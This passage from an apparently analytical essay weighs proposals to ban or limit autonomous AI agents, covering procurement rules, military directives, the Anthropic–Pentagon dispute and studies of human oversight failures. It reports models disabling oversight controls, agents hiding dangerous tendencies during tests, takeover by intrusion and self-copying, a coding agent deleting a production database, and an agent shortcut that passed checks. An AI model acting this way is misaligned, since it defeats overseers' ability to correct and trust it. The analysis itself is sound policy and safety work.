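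The paper's evidence about systems that evade control is more relevant, but it raises a problem for the paper's definition. In the experiments it cites, leading models that were strongly nudged to pursue a goal tried to disable the controls meant to oversee them. The paper treats this as a sign that systems can change their goals. But a model that disables those controls to achieve an assigned goal has not developed an objective of its own, and it could be at the first or second level of the paper's scale. The paper also says that autonomous weapons at the second level would be enough for an existential threat if they lacked responsible oversight. The ban would therefore not cover some of the systems the paper treats as most dangerous.

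Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that full autonomy is unattainable because no rational system would change its final goal, in which case a ban on systems that set their own objectives would have no effect. They reply that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, so more capable systems may well acquire it.

### Capable long-term planners

Another approach is to ban systems based on their capabilities, however closely people supervise them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes this for "long-term planning agents" that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do.

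Their argument begins with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. If an advanced system aims to get as much reward as possible and people can withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process if it gets the chance. The article extends this argument to long-term planning agents in general. A sufficiently capable agent would also be unlikely to reveal this tendency in a test, so passing tests would prove little. The authors therefore want to forbid developers to build such agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

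Whether the agent is banned here depends on how well it plans, so morning reviews and spending limits make no difference. An agent that fixes forty separate bugs in a night does not obviously plan far better than people over a long period. If the company replaced the underlying model with a much stronger one, the agent could become illegal even with the same tools, budget and engineer checking its work.

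The ban's scope therefore depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training. He considers this a poor guide to agents, because much of their ability to reason comes from computation they do while working on a task.

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 actions carries very low risk, agents may take 100. The limit can rise again once there is enough evidence about sequences of 100. The overnight agent might take thousands of actions before morning, so it would be illegal until regulators had evidence that such long sequences were safe, or at least that its sequences closely resembled safe ones.

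This rule is easier to apply than one about goals or planning ability, because an agent's actions are observable. But it depends on the assumption that developers can identify and exclude harmful actions, so that each remaining action is harmless on its own. The coding agent that deleted a production database in 2025 caused serious damage without a very long sequence of actions. The assumption is more plausible for human extinction, which is Osogami's main concern. For everyday accidents, restricting an agent's permissions would probably help more than limiting how many actions it can take in sequence.

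Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity instead, to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Adding a calculated adjustment to that activity should also turn each trait up or down. Regulators could then set a ceiling for each industry, and an absolute ceiling beyond which nobody could develop or deploy a system. The overnight agent might have to become less persistent, so that it gave up on a difficult bug and left it for the engineer. Boddy and Joseph had not yet tested the idea when they published it. Even if it works, the ceilings would also have to vary with the setting, because two copies of a model with identical measurements could have very different powers if one were confined to a sandbox and the other ran a power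 station.

A bill in the US Congress also targets capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The overnight agent is not superintelligent, so whether the bill would ban it depends on which traits count as precursors. Banning precursors lets the state act before anyone has built a superintelligence, but the broader the list, the more existing products it covers. In November 2026 the magazine Reason warned in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar prioritised a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

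### Replacing agents with something else

People would lose less under a ban if they could get the same benefits from systems that do not act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with a probability, such as how likely a drug is to work. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world, and its developers would train it to explain what people do instead of imitating them.

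Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it has no reason to choose answers for their effects. They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training task. They see signs that current systems, by contrast, become more deceptive as they grow.

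Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a given fix would work, but it could not replace the overnight agent, because somebody would have to act on the answer. The paper does describe how Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the risk is too high. This check could run while no engineer is awake. The company would decide how much risk to accept, but no person would see the individual commands, so a law requiring human control would have to specify whether such a check was enough.

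The paper presents a research plan, not a working system. It also says that society may build advanced agents despite the risks, which is partly why it proposes the guardrail. The proposal therefore complements a ban but could also weaken the case for one, because a reliable guardrail would make it safer to let agents run unattended.

### Does autonomy belong to the agent or to its use?

Several of these proposals would stop developers from building certain agents. Anthropic, which sells the widely used coding agent Claude Code, objects that how autonomously an agent acts depends on the model, the product around it and how people supervise it, so autonomy is not a fixed property of a model or system.

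Its data on Claude Code show that one agent can operate at very different levels of autonomy, sometimes for the same person on the same day. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%. These figures come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover a single product used mostly by programmers. A law that classified agents only by their autonomy could not assign Claude Code a single level.

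Feng and colleagues' work suggests that a ban could apply to the most autonomous mode a product permits. Users can switch to automatic approval only if the developer offers it, and a developer could leave the option out or make it available only inside a sandbox. This would be easier to check than how each customer uses the product, but it would also take the option away from people who use it safely. Regulators could instead regulate the organisations that use agents, as the EU's AI Act partly does, but they would have to supervise many more organisations than if they regulated developers.

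Anthropic also advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its advice is a much weaker argument against a ban on full autonomy, which would still allow an agent to work unattended between checkpoints.

### How good is the evidence that risk rises with autonomy?

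Hugging Face draws its central claim from a review that lists benefits and risks for agents in general. The review does not compare how much harm systems cause at each of the five levels. Some of the risks it lists, including false statements and excessive trust in humanlike machines, also affect chatbots that take no actions. The claim may be right, but it rests on the argument that unpredicted actions are harder to make safe.

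Anthropic's study comes closer to a measurement, and at first seems to contradict the claim. The company had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Automated checks on whether a computer system was working were among the most autonomous activities, at 8.0, but scored only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

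This does not refute Hugging Face's argument, because people tend to give agents freedom where little can go wrong. The scores don't measure what would happen if the agent that handles medical records had as much freedom as the one that monitors computers. Researchers would have to give the same agent the same task at several levels of autonomy and count the harms to find out. Claude's ratings are also rough, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest activities were security tests rather than real use.

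Cohen and colleagues argue that no experiment can establish the safety of an agent capable enough to behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so waiting for clear evidence of the worst dangers could mean waiting until a catastrophe happens. Bengio and colleagues likewise invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. This is a good reason to restrict very capable planners before anyone has measured the risk, but a much weaker reason to ban every agent that writes code, because the ordinary failures of such agents are frequent enough to study and usually small enough to survive.

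A ban on only the top level of Hugging Face's scale would also allow most delegation. Multi-step agents, which choose which functions to run, when and how, would remain legal because they do not write new code. A company could hand its invoices, customer complaints and purchasing to such agents without breaking the ban.

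## How do government purchasing rules limit AI autonomy?

A government buyer can cap an AI agent's autonomy in the purchase contract. Because the contract covers one agent doing one job, the buyer doesn't need a law or a definition that fits every product, both of which a ban on fully autonomous agents would require.

Suppose a city buys an agent to process applications for housing support. The contract could let the agent approve complete applications but leave every refusal to an official. It could also require the supplier to log each action and provide an off-switch. If the agent then sent out refusals by itself, the city could withhold payment or end the contract. Such a limit can be more precise than a general law, since the buyer knows what the agent will do and which mistakes would hurt people. It is also easier to undo because, unlike the European duties on deployers, it binds only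 the parties to the contract. If a backlog of refusals builds up, the city can ask the supplier to switch off the step that sends them to an official.

A large government buyer's terms can affect products sold to others. Once a supplier has built an approval step and a log to win a government contract, keeping them in its commercial version may cost less than maintaining two products. The terms can also affect the supplier's own suppliers. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a federal contract clause drafted in March 2026, the company would have to certify that the AI provider behind its tool met every requirement, even though its only agreement with that provider is a non-negotiable click-through agreement. If enough contractors needed the same assurance, the provider would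 have a strong reason to change the service that all its customers use.

Sometimes a supplier makes a separate version for the government instead, as Anthropic has done with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms of use had fewer restrictions than the commercial ones. Separate versions weaken the effect of government purchasing rules on other customers, whether the government wants tighter or looser limits.

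### Civilian agencies in the United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use it and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems.

M-25-21 puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agent that assesses veterans' disability claims would probably qualify. Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that limits significant harm.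 An agency that could not meet these requirements by April 2026 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or waiver.

M-25-21 lets each agency decide what oversight is "suitable." Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, but the memorandum has no such rule. One agency could require an official to decide every disability claim, and another could let the agent decide while an official monitors the overall pattern of decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular use, for instance if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

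These rules bind agencies and affect suppliers only through contracts. M-25-22 therefore directs agencies to include certain contract terms, including ones that let them meet the requirements for high-impact systems. An agency can hardly monitor an AI agent if the supplier refuses to share information about the agent's performance.

### The General Services Administration's draft clause

On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, published a draft AI contract clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the clause to M-25-22. The draft would have required contractors to use only American AI systems, disclose every AI system they used, report security incidents within 72 hours and enable human oversight by government officials, according to *GSA's New Proposed "American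 AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* on JD Supra, which publishes commentary by law firms. The clause covered AI that contractors used in their work as well as AI they supplied, according to a second JD Supra analysis.

The March draft also gave the government an irrevocable licence to use each system "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts points out that the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies.

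The draft's oversight duty required suppliers to make human intervention possible, but the licence prevented them from insisting that agencies use it. For example, if a supplier's terms had forbidden customers to let its agent refuse benefits without a person's decision, the supplier would still have had to give officials a way to intervene. But an agency could have ignored the prohibition and let the agent refuse claims alone, if that was lawful.

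Industry criticized the draft heavily, and GSA published a substantially revised version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new text scales back the sweeping licence. The June version also replaces the ban on foreign components with a preference for language models from US companies, and it requires the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating for cause. Jenner & Block, another law firm, adds that the March draft could have applied to a contractor using AI tools in virtually any context, and that the June version narrows that scope.

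The June text was a proposed rule, with comments due on 3 August 2026, so it was not yet binding. If the final clause keeps the narrower licence, suppliers to civilian agencies will be better able to insist on their own limits.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It is an internal policy that governs how the department develops, buys and uses these weapons, and the department can change it without congressional approval.

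Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, battlefield and task. Human judgment requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it does not require them to control it manually.

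A commander might, for example, send a drone to patrol an area for two hours and destroy any enemy air-defence radar it finds. Nobody approves each individual attack, but the mission could still satisfy the directive if the commander understood how the drone behaves and chose the area and time limit carefully. In the terms used for office agents, there may be no human in the loop when the drone fires, and perhaps none on the loop.

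The directive makes autonomous weapons harder to approve but does not ban them. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, do not need the senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

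The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its requirement of human judgment does not cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network and chooses its own targets there. Other military rules and the law of war still apply. This gap is important for takeover because a misaligned system that could break into computers might gain resources and copy itself without firing a weapon. The exclusion probably made more sense in 2012, when software could not plan a long intrusion by itself.

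### The 2026 rewrite and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI that, among other things, ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence authorisation bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into statute and create a database of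 failures and near misses.

These provisions are stricter than the directive in some respects, but Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only flat prohibition in the weapons provisions concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, although Liang finds this part less specific than rival Democratic proposals.

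Another provision, more relevant to gradual disempowerment, would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects essential skills among its personnel. Operators need those skills because a fail-safe that returns control to them helps little if they no longer know how to do the job.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but with much more discretion. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass the full Congress. The House version would let the Pentagon set its own limits and would add little to what NSPM-11 had already ordered.

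### Human checks on AI-assisted targeting

Much military AI only sorts intelligence and suggests targets. A person selects the target and decides whether to attack, so these tools mostly do not need the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons.

Government purchasing rules for AI became controversial in 2026. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In April, Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and had said that humans made the final decisions.

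That assurance describes a human in the loop, but not how much the human checks. An officer who accepts forty suggested targets in an hour still makes the final decisions, but this oversight could be nominal. The Senate draft's requirement to keep the data and logic behind target selection would at least let investigators reconstruct what information the officer had.

A bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, goes further than the directive by covering AI-enabled weapons as well as autonomous ones. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the bill would forbid these weapons from killing deliberately unless there is "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". The "or" suggests that meaningful supervision could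 be enough without approval of each strike. The bill returns to "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its legal standard.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In the cases so far, the buyer decided whether to set a limit. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the seller set a limit that the Pentagon wanted removed.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means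 of enforcing them. While the prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and identified no supply-chain risk.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

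On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential, an inconsistency that the court later held against the government.

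Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon instead signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor.

### The reasons on each side

Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not good enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote in emails to the Pentagon that the model could not carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

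The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Hegseth said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of a mission-critical product creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

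Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. This was the weakest part of the government's case, because the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

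The objection about who decides is much stronger, because voters can remove a government that misuses autonomous weapons but have no say over Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic's reliability argument does not fully resolve this objection, since a government could in principle judge for itself whether a weapon works. But unreliability is a good reason for a company to refuse to supply a product for a job the product cannot do safely.

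### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order later that month. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that, for the time being, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it on other projects.

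On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without a fair process. She also found that the designation did not fit the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which undermined the claim that Anthropic was hostile. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits, and she left the government free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

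The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition of supply-chain risk covers manipulation by any person and does not mention an adversary. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the definition required no hostile motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. To "manipulate" a system could mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to allow something. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this treats an open contractual restriction like a hostile act.

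The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement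 of restrictions".

At the May hearing, two of the judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous warfare. If a model's behaviour is hard to predict, the Pentagon has reason both to distrust its supplier and to keep a person in charge of whatever model it buys instead.

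Lin's decision against the government under a different statute was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled in the government's favour in September. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

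### When the buyer removes the cap

A complete victory for Anthropic would clear its name and let it compete for business, but it would not restore the cap on autonomy. The Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and buy from companies that agree. A limit that exists only in the seller's terms lasts only as long as the buyer accepts it, so a buyer can remove an autonomy cap as well as impose one.

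Government purchasing power could spread a cap on autonomy to other customers, but it can also discourage suppliers from offering one. Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", largely because military contractors are also its customers. A smaller company might give up its limits long before a dispute reached a judge.

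Once a contract allows any lawful use, limits on autonomous weapons have to come from law and military policy. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after review, and the Pentagon, which wants fewer restrictions, is rewriting it. The Senate's provisions would also allow them, but would put the duties to supervise and intervene into a statute, which the Pentagon and its suppliers could not waive by agreement.

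## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

A duty to supervise an AI system protects people only if the supervisor notices when something goes wrong. Suppose a company's AI agents send a clerk 400 approval requests a day, two of which would do harm if approved. That makes ten harmful requests in a five-day week. A clerk who catches 90% of them misses one a week, while a clerk who catches 20% misses eight.

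Suppose a clerk receives 400 requests a day, two of which should be refused. An eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each request. A perfect clerk would approve 398 of them, or 99.5%, while a clerk who approves everything unread would approve all 400. Both satisfy a rule that requires a person to approve every action, and their records look much alike. The company may not learn of the two wrong approvals for months.

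### The irony of automation

The classic account of why supervisors miss errors comes from industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Ironically, automation makes both jobs harder.

Even highly motivated people can't watch a nearly uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person asked to approve an AI's actions can click the button without noticing what they're approving.

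Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Physical skills lose their fine timing, and people recall knowledge less easily the less they use it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner, even though handling a failure takes more skill than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.

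The loss of skill may stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated system usually learned the job by hand. A clerk who entered invoices for ten years may recognise an implausible price at once, but a later clerk who has only approved the agent's drafts may never learn which prices are plausible.

Companies often install an automatic system because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, even a practiced operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking such a system an impossible task.

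Her paper analyzes industrial control, and applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation. The evidence from AI users is thin on loss of skill in particular. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. To measure such a loss, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after a long period of using it.

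### Automation bias

Even an alert overseer can make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to the system instead of looking for independent evidence. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

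Wrong suggestions can make even very experienced radiologists much less accurate. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

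Expertise helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the supposed AI's suggestion was incorrect. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The figures therefore show how doctors respond to advice they think comes from AI and don't predict the error rate of any real product.

Doctors also make mistakes when language models give them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that half the physicians could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All could reject the advice or choose not to read it. Average diagnostic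 accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the second group's accuracy in those cases was about 23 percentage points lower than the first group's.

These physicians' training in AI evidently did not fully protect them from automation bias. Green reports that in earlier studies, too, the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations of the output did not reliably help either, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias and able to interpret a system's output.

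But people do not always defer. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake of trusting the software too much, judging matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Both the judges and the police had trouble telling good advice from bad.

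### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. In 2023 the professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to "hire" or "lend" to. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

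One group of 460 decided without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

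The advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians. An overseer can therefore reject an AI's advice often and still pass on its bias. This undermines a test that some regulators have suggested, which treats oversight as nominal if the person nearly always agrees with the machine, because frequent disagreement doesn't show that the person is catching the machine's errors.

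However, most participants in the experiment would have earned more by following either AI every time, so accepting the discriminatory advice was not a mistake by the standards of the game. That may make the experiment more realistic, because in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A recruiter might notice that the screening agent favors men but accept its recommendations anyway because the employer seems content. Teaching recruiters to spot bias would not solve that problem. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

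### Checking an agent's work

A recruiter with a ranked list has one recommendation to assess, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it delivers a result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a system in which five agents worked together to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and few people would read the 7,230-word log to check the names of two cities.

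Checking only an agent's answer is quicker than checking its steps, but can miss errors. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging the speed of each fly and then of the group. The agent measured a single fly and used it to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the result was within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

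Better displays might help people review those steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people supervised the agent on several tasks at once, using its existing display of plans, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but there were only two.

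The researchers then tried three kinds of summary and used what they learned to build a new interface, which showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence was large. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

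Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the failed checks, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks of their own, some never ran a test that could have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

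Such results help reconcile the experiments with cases where oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that human operators have successfully taken over from self-driving cars that were getting into danger, and that millions of users have spotted false statements by chatbots. A car drifting towards a wall is much easier to notice than a wrong bank account number on an otherwise normal invoice. A misaligned agent that wanted to avoid attention would presumably try to make its errors as inconspicuous as the wrong account number.

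Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, a clear enough view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. The chance to intervene helps little if the overseer cannot tell when to do so. Yet the builders of the agents Passi and Singh studied had concentrated on intervention, and to some extent on control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

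### Approval fatigue

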